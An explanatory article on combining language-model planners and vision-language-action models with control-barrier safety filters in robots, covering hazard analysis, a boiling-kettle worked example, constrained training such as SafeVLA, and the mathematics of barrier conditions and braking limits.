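# Language-model planners combined with control-theoretic safety filters in robots

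## The parts of a language-directed robot

A language-directed robot takes its task in ordinary speech or text. A person says "put the cup on the shelf", and software converts that sentence and the robot's camera images into motor commands. As of 2026, neural networks do most of this conversion. They are trained on examples, which gives no guarantee about any particular motion, so some engineers place a safety filter between the networks and the motors. The filter is a calculation from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems by feedback. It checks every motion command and alters any that would lead to a collision or another state the designer has ruled out.

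The protection this provides depends on what the filter can measure and whether a given harm appears in those measurements.

### From the sentence to the motors

*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a robot as working in a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings, models select an action, controllers turn the action into commands, motors carry them out, and new measurements inform the next choice.

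The cup request usually goes first to a language-model planner, which turns an instruction and a scene description into steps, tool calls or motion goals. Here the steps might be to find the cup, grasp it, carry it to the shelf, let go, and check that it is standing. Google DeepMind offers this layer as a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that received nearly the same request, with a watering can and a bin on the bottom shelf in place of the cup. Planning is slow by robotic standards. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions, or about one every four seconds.

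Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot motion commands. Some robots have a VLA and no separate planner. Large networks take time to compute, and *LeVERB* (2025) notes that this causes delayed or jerky motion, which can make a humanoid lose its balance. Many designers therefore split the VLA into a slow part and a fast part, and *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists eleven such designs. In Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, the network that interprets scenes and language runs 7 to 9 times a second (7–9 Hz), and the one that controls motion runs at 200 Hz. The slow network has 7 billion parameters and the fast one has 80 million, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026), and they communicate only through a single fixed-length list of numbers. The two rates can be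 much closer, as in *NebulaVLA* (2026), which pairs roughly 10 Hz with roughly 20 Hz.

Other VLAs save time by producing several actions at once. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the models in the benchmark *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), outputs eight. The arm starts a new action every 50 milliseconds, but the network runs only once every 400 milliseconds, and no new camera image affects the motion between runs. When the testers slowed the arm to five actions a second, the interval between runs grew to 1.6 seconds. *LIBERO-RIG* attributes about 78 percent of the model's lost performance to this interval.

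The safety filter comes next. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one for a seven-joint arm. Their system computes the joint velocities that would produce a desired hand velocity. The filter checks those joint velocities, changes them where necessary and sends them to the arm, 45 times a second.

The low-level controller and the motors come last. In the humanoid of *HWAM* (2026), a tracking controller adapts the requested trajectory to the joint sensor readings, and servos drive the joints. Contact and the robot's own dynamics can still make the motion differ from the request. This matters for the filter because it approves a command rather than a motion. The guarantee given by Brunke and colleagues depends on the assumption that the arm executes joint velocities as commanded.

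The third column below is plain arithmetic: how far a hand moving at one meter per second travels between two updates.

| Layer | Rate | Travel between updates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, next action in a task | about one per 4 s | 4 m | Figure |
| VLA that outputs eight actions at a time | 2.5 Hz | 40 cm | *LIBERO-RIG* |
| Slow half of a split VLA | 7–9 Hz | 11–14 cm | Figure |
| Fast half of a split VLA | 200 Hz | 5 mm | Figure |
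| Safety filter | 45 Hz | 2.2 cm | Brunke and colleagues |
| Low-level controller | 1,000 Hz | 1 mm | Figure |

These figures come from different machines and don't describe a single design. For example, a 45 Hz filter could not check every command from a 200 Hz motion network, so a builder who wanted both would have to speed up the filter or let some commands through unchecked. Not every robot has a filter. Figure describes none for Helix 02 and credits safe execution to its lowest layer, a learned network of 10 million parameters that balances the body and tracks the requested joint positions. That may work well, but it differs from a filter because nobody has written down which states the network must keep the robot out of.

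### What the filter does

A filter takes as input the *nominal command*, the motion command that the planner or policy proposes before any filter changes it. (A policy is anything that turns observations into actions, such as a VLA.) For the cup, the nominal command might be seven joint velocities that together move the hand toward the shelf.

The *safe set* is the set of robot and scene states that the designer has declared acceptable. It has to exclude states that will inevitably lead to a violation, even if they satisfy every limit now, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. Suppose the arm may touch nothing except the cup, and the hand is approaching the shelf at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate of at most $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 10 centimeters at 1 m/s and 5 m/s². A hand 5 centimeters from the shelf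 at that speed hasn't touched it yet but will hit it whatever command comes next. The safe set should therefore contain only states in which the remaining distance $d$ is at least $v^2/(2a)$.

*Forward invariance* means that a system which starts in the safe set stays in it. This depends on the commands as well as the set, since bad commands can drive a robot out of any set. The designer has to show that every state in the set has at least one permitted command that keeps the robot inside. For the hand and the shelf, that command is full braking.

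A *safety filter* is a component that checks each nominal command and changes or replaces it if it would lead out of the safe set. Each such change or replacement is an *intervention*. Most filters look for the permitted command closest to the nominal one. If they find none, they use a *fallback*, an action known to be safe, such as braking to a stop. The filter does not intervene while the cup is far from the shelf, but close to the shelf it might reduce the forward speed without changing the sideways speed.

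None of this depends on where the command comes from. Brunke and colleagues ran their filter with a person steering the arm by remote control and with learned policies in a kitchen.

### Two lines of work

Safety filters are older than language-model planners. In 2005 Tomlin and co-workers published a method for computing reachable sets, the states a system could be in after a given time (cited in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, 2026). Reachability can find the largest possible safe set, but as Schoellig and colleagues note, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The control barrier function, which Wieland and Allgöwer proposed in 2007 (cited in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, 2025), needs far less computation. It is a formula that is zero or positive inside the safe set, and the filter limits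 how fast its value can decrease. A widely cited 2016 paper turned it into a small optimization problem that a computer can solve at every control step. However, a suitable formula is often hard to find and usually covers only part of the largest safe set. A third kind, the predictive safety filter, plans a short backup trajectory at each step and lets a command through only if the backup still works afterward. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites a 2021 paper for the use of this filter with learned controllers.

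The current kind of language-directed robot dates from about 2022, and Gao and colleagues describe several early examples. In Code as Policies, a language model wrote short programs using perception and control functions the robot already had. PaLM-E fed camera data into the language model, so one network took in both the request and the scene. RT-2 also output robot actions, and it could follow commands that were not in its robot training data, such as placing an object on a particular number or icon.

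Companies took over much of the development after that. Physical Intelligence, a start-up, announced its first general policy, π0, in October 2024. Its π0.7 followed in April 2026, with a language model of 4 billion parameters and a motion network of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company claims in *π0.7* (2026) that the model can perform tasks it was not trained on. Figure's Helix controlled a humanoid's upper body in 2025, and Helix 02 controls the whole body, as eWeek reported in February 2026 in *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. Google DeepMind launched Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, as Francis (2025) reported in *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5*. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a planner that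 calls a VLA as one tool among several, and Gemini Robotics 2 came out on July 30.

Outside builders can now use some of these models. Google's newest planner is open to developers, though its VLAs are available only to early-access partners, and since October 13, 2026 Physical Intelligence has offered its latest models through a cloud beta service. A builder who uses somebody else's model over a network can't inspect it closely or test in advance every task that customers will think of. Much of a filter's appeal seems to be that it works without such inspection or testing, because it runs on the robot and checks the model's output.

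### Why methods from safe reinforcement learning carry over

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, and a policy in training will try dangerous actions. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the policy within limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) covers a branch that overlaps heavily with the filters above. In several of the systems it reviews, a small optimization problem corrects the policy's action before the machine executes it. With little change, such a filter can also correct a VLA's actions, because a robot arm has four properties that make this easier.

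The arm's state can be measured, since sensors in the joints report the angles many times a second. Its dynamics are partly known. Schoellig and colleagues model a machine as the sum of a part from prior knowledge and a part learned from data. For an arm that follows velocity commands, prior knowledge supplies most of the model, because the next joint angle is the present one plus velocity times the time step. The limit can be written as a function that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to the shelf minus the braking distance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can move the arm only through the list of numbers it outputs. The outputs entry on the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reads, in full, "Robot actions as numerical values."

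A software agent's actions are text, such as emails, shell commands and database queries. No instrument measures how close an email is to doing harm, and no equation predicts what its recipient will do next.

Besides directing the arm, a planner like ER 1.6 can call web search and functions that the builder has written, so if one of those functions unlocks a door, a safety filter on the arm will not stop it. The robot can also measure its arm well but its surroundings much less well. Gao and colleagues point out that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact uncertain. A humanoid in a kitchen has both of the problems that Kushwaha and Biron name as the main obstacles to using these methods at scale: many state variables, and surroundings that sensors capture only in part.

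Safe reinforcement learning methods aim at different kinds of safety. A common formulation limits the *expected* total penalty for violations. If each collision carries a penalty of 1 and the limit is 0.1 per run, a robot that hits something once in every ten runs meets the requirement. Filters that enforce forward invariance allow no collisions as long as their assumptions hold, so robot builders borrow these filters, rather than the limits on expected penalties, when they want to rule out a particular harm.

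### Where meaning comes in

The central difficulty is that many harms depend on what objects are, which a filter that works on numbers can miss. Suppose the cup is full and its path to the shelf crosses above an open laptop. The air there is free space, so the arm can move through it at a modest speed, touch nothing, and stay inside any safe set defined by shapes and distances. Yet a single bump could spill the drink and ruin the laptop.

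Brunke and colleagues steered a robot arm by remote control through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each, and measured the share of time steps in which it broke any limit, including commonsense limits such as "no water above the laptop". With a dry sponge among books, the arm broke a limit 11 percent of the time without a filter and never with an ordinary geometric filter. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, it broke a limit 59 percent of the time without a filter and still 42 percent with the geometric filter. Five runs per case is a small sample, but the difference between sponge and water is what one would expect if the geometric filter has no term for the held object.

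To address the problem, Google DeepMind's model card recommends using a reasoning model for judgments about meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware. The reasoning model also does some physical safety work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person comes near and has it resume once the area is clear. But a learned model's judgment does not guarantee forward invariance, which means that a robot that starts in a safe state stays in safe states. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

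Brunke and colleagues tried to make the safety filter account for what objects are. They had a language model list the dangerous combinations of objects, turned each into a region that the robot's hand must not enter, and recorded no violations in 40 runs. Because the list they used to count violations came from the same language model, the result shows only that the arm followed the rules. A filter cannot determine whether its rules cover everything that could go wrong with a cup of water.

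## Listing the hazards and deciding which a filter can handle

A safety filter enforces only the limits that someone has specified, so the designer must first list the hazards. The designer then assigns each one to at least one layer of protection: the safety filter, a check of the plan before the robot moves, the training of the models, a hardware stop that limits or cuts motor power, or a human who can answer a question or take over. To decide whether the safety filter can handle a hazard, the designer answers three questions about measurements and commands.

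### Making the list

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary from ISO 12100, an international standard for machine safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes within reach of the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. A robot can't remove the hazard of boiling water, but it can often prevent a hazardous situation by keeping the water away from people.

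One established way to build the list is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out its four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the system as controllers that command a process, find the unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives six prompts for finding unsafe commands. A command can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. If a robot releases a kettle too early, the kettle falls. If the command to switch off the cooktop is absent, the burner stays on, a hazard that a list of possible collisions would not include.

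STPA also covers accidents in which every component works correctly. The full cup carried over a laptop is an example, since the planner and the filter can both work as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts STPA on this point with older methods for finding broken parts.

Obi and colleagues use a language model to list the hazards. It examines the command alone, then adds the scene, then adds the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, for a total of 12 combinations. The model has to flag any missing information about the person instead of assuming the safest case. For example, the danger of "bring the hot coffee to my daughter" depends heavily on the daughter's age.

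Injury records are another source. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) drew its categories from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and a US database of product injuries, while *CAPSafe* (2026) relied on earlier research, brainstorming and exploration with a language model. A designer probably needs both records and brainstorming, because records cover the accidents people have, while brainstorming can find mistakes that a robot may make but hardly any person would. However, nothing indicates when brainstorming has found all of those mistakes.

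### Three questions for each hazard

Aviation provides a case that a filter handles well. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, recount how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Three things made this possible, and a designer can ask about each of them for any hazard:

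1. Does the robot measure a variable that reveals the hazard? (The aircraft measured its altitude and motion.)
2. Is there a function of that variable that falls to zero before the harm? (Roughly, the height remaining minus the height needed to pull out.)
3. Is there always an available command that keeps the function positive? (Pulling up, if it starts early enough.)

**Measurement.** In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and trained two filters to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter with color and infrared cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter with only a color camera failed in 85 percent of trials. The researchers estimated that a color image removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was overheating,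 and an infrared image removed 80 percent. A classifier that used only the color image was still right 87 percent of the time, apparently because most images showed safe wax. Its score was 63 percent when safe and unsafe images counted equally, so plain accuracy is a poor measure of whether a camera can detect overheating.

The filter also has to receive the measurement. *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a thermal camera so that a vision-language-action model (VLA) could distinguish a hot bottle from an otherwise identical cold one. But its filter uses only the distance between the arm and its surroundings, so the bottle's temperature does not affect the filter.

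A filter needs a safety function that gives warning before a failure begins. Kim and colleagues also had an arm tip an opaque bottle of rice. The color camera showed a spill clearly once it had begun, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. A predictor that used only the camera rated a spill unlikely for over half of the action sequences that then caused one. When a touch sensor on the finger was added, this happened only once. The function's value should also fall gradually as the robot approaches failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows that a filter trained on a safe-or-unsafe classifier may be unable to distinguish safer commands from riskier ones until the last moment.

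For a kettle, the designer can write the function by hand. Treat the kettle as an open cylinder of radius $r$ with the water surface a distance $c$ below the rim. Tilting it by an angle $\theta$ raises the water on the low side by $r\tan\theta$, so a suitable function is

$$h = \arctan(c/r) - \theta.$$

A kettle with a radius of 8 centimeters spills at a tilt of 14 degrees when the water is 2 centimeters below the rim, and at 37 degrees when it is 6 centimeters below. Unless the robot can measure the fill level, for instance by weighing the kettle with a force sensor in its wrist, it has to assume the kettle is full.

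A filter can prevent a collision only if the robot has an available command that avoids it. The hand 5 centimeters from the shelf has none, because even full braking comes too late. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, a function qualifies as a control barrier function (CBF) only if commands within the motors' limits can keep the system safe.

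Avoiding two hazards can also require conflicting commands. Braking makes the water surface slope, and if the full kettle described above is held level, the water reaches the rim at a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². An arm that could stop from 1 m/s in 10 centimeters therefore needs 20 centimeters to avoid spilling. If the designer tuned the collision limit with an empty hand, the filter would brake hard enough to spill boiling water when it stopped the arm from hitting the cupboard.

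### The boiling kettle

Suppose a person tells a mobile robot, "bring the boiling kettle to the table". The robot has joint sensors and cameras. A laptop is on its route, and a toddler lives in the house.

| Hazard | Measured variable? | Function that reaches zero before the harm? | Command always available? | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a cupboard | Yes: joint angles and cupboard position | Yes: distance minus braking distance | Yes: brake | Motion filter |
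| Arm moves too fast near a person | Yes, if the cameras detect the person | Yes: speed limit that tightens with distance | Yes for the arm's own speed, but a person can still walk into it | Motion filter, hardware stop |
| Kettle tilts | Tilt yes, fill level only with an extra sensor | Yes: spill angle minus tilt | Yes, if the arm keeps enough room to brake gently | Motion filter |
| Kettle passes over a laptop | Positions yes, "water" and "electronics" only as labels | Only once somebody adds a rule | Yes: stop short or go around | Motion filter with an added rule |
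| Robot sets the kettle down within a toddler's reach | Kettle's position yes, toddler's later position no | Only a stand-in, such as distance from the table edge | Only until the hand opens | Plan check, human |
| Hob stays on | Only with a sensor for heat or the knob | Yes, if sensed: time left before the burner must be off | No: adjusting the carrying motion doesn't turn the knob | Plan check |
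| Kettle holds the wrong liquid, such as descaling acid | No | No | No | Human |
| Person gives the instruction in order to injure someone | No | No | No: refusing is a decision about the task | Training, plan check, human |

The cupboard is the only hazard for which all three answers are an unqualified yes. The same could be true of the laptop, because a rule about objects can be turned into a region for the arm to avoid, as Brunke and colleagues did in their filter for the cup of water.

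When a filter can't handle a hazard, the reason often points to an alternative. If the measurement is missing, the designer can add a sensor or have the robot ask a person. If there is no usable function, the designer can leave the hazard to the plan check or to training. If there is no safe command, the remaining options are lower speeds, a softer arm, or refusing the job. Obi and colleagues' system makes similar decisions before the robot moves. It rejects commands with serious hazards that can't be prevented, such as throwing a knife at a person, and asks for clarification when an important fact is missing.

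Assigning a hazard to two layers helps only if the layers fail separately. Gao and colleagues likewise hold that a checker is effective only if failures are sufficiently independent. If the planner and the filter get their object labels from the same vision model, one wrong label can make both fail.

### How hazards pass a geometric filter

A geometric filter has functions of position, shape, speed and force only. Hazards get past it in six ways.

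A hazard may depend on a property that the filter's state doesn't include. If the state records only a liquid's volume and weight, the filter can receive the same numbers for descaling acid and water. Sometimes none of the robot's sensors can detect the property. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can't detect spoiled milk before serving it because it has no sense of smell.

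The vision system can also mislabel an object. If it takes a closed laptop for a tray, a rule about electronics won't apply to it, even if the filter has the laptop's exact shape and position. Recognizing hazards from images alone is hard. In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in simulated kitchens. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 52.5 percent of the hazards from images alone and 92.5 percent when it also had an accurate text description of the scene.

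Many tasks require contact that a collision filter would forbid. To move a kettle, for example, a robot has to grip it and set it down on a table. The designer therefore exempts some objects from the filter, but the exemption may also allow a crushing grip or a finger on hot metal. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a narrower rule, under which the robot must not touch or disturb a named set of objects, directly or through something it moves, but may touch other things. The robot can then do its task, but somebody still has to choose which objects to protect.

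In other cases the harm comes later. When the robot releases a kettle near the edge of a table, nothing is spilling and nobody is close. A toddler arrives ten minutes later, when the filter has no motion left to correct. Sinha and colleagues consider a long delay between the violation and the harm typical of hazards that depend on meaning.

A robot can cause harm by failing to act. Slowing or redirecting the arm will not switch off the hob, because the robot has to put down the kettle, reach for the knob and turn it. The wax experiment is a partial exception, because the filter lifted the pan when the proposed command would have left it on the heat. But the pan was already in the robot's hand, and one short motion was enough. For most omissions the planner has to add a step, and it may not do so even when it recognizes the hazard. In Torres-Fonseca and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized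 every fire hazard from images but corrected only 29.4 percent of them. With the text description, it corrected them all.

The goal itself may be harmful. A filter stops a malicious instruction only when carrying it out requires a motion the filter already forbids. For example, a filter that keeps hot liquid away from people will block an order to pour the kettle over someone, but it may allow an order to leave the kettle beside a crib, since every motion could be within limits.

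### Comparison with published taxonomies

Most published taxonomies sort hazards by injury, origin or attack, so the same hazard appears under different headings. Choi and colleagues use seven categories of physical risk and would class the kettle above the laptop as electrical. *MADRA* (2025) has ten household categories and lists electric shock among hazards of interaction. In Obi and colleagues' scheme, the kettle is a physical hazard that appears only when the scene is considered along with the command. These categories help in listing hazards, but they don't determine which layer should handle each one. For example, Choi and colleagues' category of slips, trips and falls could include both an arm that knocks somebody over and a puddle that the robot leaves behind, but a filter can prevent only the first.

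The taxonomy by Sinha and colleagues comes closest to the three questions. It places hazards on a spectrum from physical to semantic, according to how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. These criteria roughly match the questions about measurement and warning, but they leave out whether a safe command exists. The taxonomy also covers a wider range of hazards than the kettle table, including insulting gestures, secret recordings of people at home, and robots that deceive their owners. A motion filter would stop few of these.

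Researchers disagree about whether listing hazards can work at all. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to enumerate all the rare constraints that depend on meaning. Obi and colleagues wrote a library of hazards by hand. When the language model identifies a hazard that the library lacks, their system refuses to proceed and asks the user to add it. Hazards that both the library and the model miss still get through, so Sinha and colleagues' objection holds for an open-ended household robot, though it is weaker for a machine that does three tasks in one kitchen.

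Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that a single check before execution is fundamentally insufficient, because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. For example, tilting the kettle by 20 degrees is harmless when it is half empty but spills water when it is full. A filter partly answers this objection because it recalculates at every step, provided it is given the fill level. They also argue that actions that are safe individually can add up to an unsafe result, which is harder for a filter to address. Its guarantee covers a whole sequence of motions, but only for the variables in its functions. A robot that put the kettle near the table edge and then drove out of the room would satisfy all of those functions.

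## Building a barrier filter

When a robot can measure a hazard and avoid it by moving differently, a designer can either train the policy until it seldom causes the harm or add a filter that corrects the policy's commands while the robot runs. The filter applies its limit at every control step, whereas training limits the harm only on average.

### Limiting expected cost in training

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) further trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) in simulated homes after it had learned household tasks by imitation. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. They defined five kinds of unsafe event: colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner, hitting an obstacle that had left the camera's view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down something precariously placed, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.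 Each violation added a cost of 1, and a repeated collision added 1 at every time step.

The policy learns to maximize its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later steps slightly less weight, and $b$ is a budget. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 percent of the cost of FLaRe, an existing method that trains for task success alone. For finding objects, this came to about 2.3. The training algorithm puts a price on cost, raises it while the average cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under. A simpler version of FLaRe that subtracted the costs from the reward found the object in 75 percent of runs, at an average cost of 4.8. SafeVLA found it in 86.5 percent, at a cost of 1.9.

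SafeVLA's average costs on the three tasks totaled 10.3, against 62.8 for FLaRe, a reduction of 84 percent. Its average success rate was also slightly higher, at 81 percent against 78. When the researchers gave both policies tasks that neither could complete, FLaRe's average cost was 72 and SafeVLA's was 2.2.

These are large improvements, but a budget of 2.3 would still allow the robot to break a rule in every run. The average cost also depends on how closely conditions resemble those in training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colors, lighting or materials in the object-finding task, it rose to between 2.5 and 3.2, over budget in every case. A policy they trained in one-room scenes without the staged hazards had a cost of 5.0.

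The total cost can also fall while one type of hazard becomes more common. In a breakdown by type, corners and blind spots made up 96 percent of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA reduced them from 11.5 to 1.6 per run, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. With numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance, but the training allows it because touching a stove counts the same as bumping into a door.

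The advantage of training is that it can address harms for which nobody has a warning function. A simulator can detect that a knife has fallen off a counter and penalize the policy, even if no formula predicts which nudge will make it fall. However, training still needs a way to detect the harm. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that camera data seldom come with step-by-step safety labels, so it uses a vision-language model to score the scenes. Trial and error is also riskier on a real machine than in text generation, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out, so simulation is the natural place for it. Zhang and colleagues moved their pick-up policy from simulation to a real two-armed robot, and they describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation.

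*VLSA* (2025), which proposes a barrier filter called AEGIS, argues that training alone does not enforce a boundary while the robot is running. But *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that run-time corrections do not train the policy to avoid costs that arise later in a task. A filter may also reduce task success, since the policy never learned to work with altered commands.

A builder can use both methods. Training makes unsafe commands rarer, so the filter intervenes less often, and the filter catches the remaining ones that its functions cover. *ShieldVLA* also handles safety during training, but it replaces the budget with an estimate of which states the robot can still recover from. It reports 57 percent less safety cost than SafeVLA on average.

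### The barrier condition

A barrier filter limits how fast the control barrier function (CBF) $h$, which is zero or positive in the safe set, may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

The designer chooses the positive constant $\alpha$. When $h$ is large, the condition allows it to fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as $h$ approaches zero, and when $h$ reaches zero, it may not fall at all.

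To see why $h$ never turns negative, multiply it by $e^{\alpha t}$. The product changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\right),$$

and the barrier condition makes the bracket zero or positive. The product therefore never drops below its starting value $h(0)$, which means that

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

If the robot starts in the safe set, the right-hand side is never negative, so the robot stays in the set, a property called forward invariance.

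*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays in a set if $h$ is not falling whenever the system is at the boundary. Nagumo's condition does not restrict $h$ anywhere else. Some later versions required $h$ never to fall, which is safe but would prevent a gripper from approaching anything. The condition with $\alpha$ is stricter than Nagumo's but looser than these later versions.

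If noise or an inaccurate model puts the robot slightly outside the safe set, $h$ is negative and $-\alpha h$ is positive, so the filter requires $h$ to rise until the robot is back inside.

### A gripper and an object

Suppose a gripper must stay at least 0.10 m from an object and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. With $d$ for the distance in meters, the barrier function is $h = d - 0.10$. When the gripper approaches at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $dh/dt = -v$ and the barrier condition becomes

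$$v \le 2(d - 0.10).$$

At 0.30 m from the object, $h$ is 0.20 and the gripper may approach at up to 0.40 m/s. If the policy commands 0.60 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.40 m/s. The speed limit falls to 0.10 m/s at 0.15 m and to zero at 0.10 m. If the policy keeps commanding 0.60 m/s, the gripper slows smoothly as it nears 0.10 m, without ever reaching it. One second after passing 0.30 m, it is 0.127 m from the object and moving at about 0.05 m/s.

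A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter act earlier. The filter starts to reduce a command of 0.60 m/s at a distance of 0.70 m with $\alpha = 1$, 0.40 m with $\alpha = 2$, and 0.20 m with $\alpha = 6$.

A real command is usually a list of numbers rather than one speed, so the filter needs a rule for choosing among the permitted commands. Control engineers write the motion of many machines as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

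where $x$ is the state, $u$ the command, $f$ the part of the motion that happens regardless of the command, and $g$ the effect of the command. The filter then solves a quadratic program (QP), the small optimization problem that finds the permitted command closest to the nominal one:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

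The left side of the constraint is $dh/dt$, written in terms of the command. Because the command enters it linearly, the problem is easy enough to solve at every control step. With one constraint and no motor limits, the solution has an explicit formula.

Suppose a gripper that moves in three dimensions is 0.30 m from the object, and the nominal command is 0.60 m/s toward it and 0.20 m/s sideways. The QP reduces the speed toward the object to 0.40 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, if "closest" refers to the velocity of the hand. If the filter instead minimizes the change in the speeds of seven joints, it can also alter the hand's sideways motion, so a designer has to decide how to measure the size of a change.

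Ames and colleagues prove that such a filter keeps the robot in the safe set if several conditions hold. The function $h$ must be smooth, with a slope that does not vanish at the boundary, and the filtered command must not jump as the state changes. Every state must also have at least one permitted command. A designer can easily overlook this last condition because it depends on what the motors can do.

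### Why the barrier needs the braking limit

The calculation for the gripper assumed that the arm takes on any commanded speed at once. Now suppose that it can brake at no more than 0.3 m/s². From 0.40 m/s it needs

$$\frac{0.40^2}{2 \times 0.3} = 0.27 \text{ m}$$

to stop, but at a distance of 0.30 m it has only 0.20 m left before the limit. Even with full braking it overruns the boundary by about 7 cm and comes to rest 3 cm from the object. The solver made no mistake, since 0.40 m/s did satisfy the barrier condition.

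The speed limit falls faster than the arm can slow down. An arm that follows the limit exactly has to brake at $\alpha v$, which is 0.8 m/s² at 0.40 m/s. The table compares the speed the filter permits with the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time.

| Distance to object | $h$ | Speed permitted with $\alpha = 2$ | Highest speed that allows a stop at 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.60 | 1.20 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
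| 0.40 m | 0.30 | 0.60 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 | 0.40 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.15 | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 | 0.10 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

The filter permits speeds that are too high when the robot is more than 0.25 m from the object, and it is stricter than necessary close to the object. A filter like this could pass every test with a slow policy but fail with a fast one.

One remedy is a smaller $\alpha$. If the gripper never moves faster than 0.60 m/s, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 keeps the required braking within 0.3 m/s². But the filter would then start slowing the gripper 1.30 m from the object, which is farther than many robot arms can reach.

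It is usually better to put the braking distance into the barrier function, like the pull-out height in the aircraft example. With $a$ for the available braking,

$$h_b = d - 0.10 - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The command is now an acceleration $u$, and as long as the gripper is approaching,

$$\frac{dh_b}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Full braking, $u = -a$, makes this rate zero. That satisfies the barrier condition whenever $h_b$ is zero or positive, so the filter always has a permitted command. A gripper that is 0.50 m away and approaching at 0.40 m/s has an $h_b$ of 0.13, and with $\alpha = 2$ it must brake at 0.1 m/s² or more. At $h_b = 0$ it must brake fully. A gripper moving at 0.60 m/s can keep its speed until it is 1.00 m from the object, and it must brake fully by 0.70 m.

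The distance alone is not a CBF for the slow-braking arm under the definition in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), because the arm's motors cannot always satisfy the condition.

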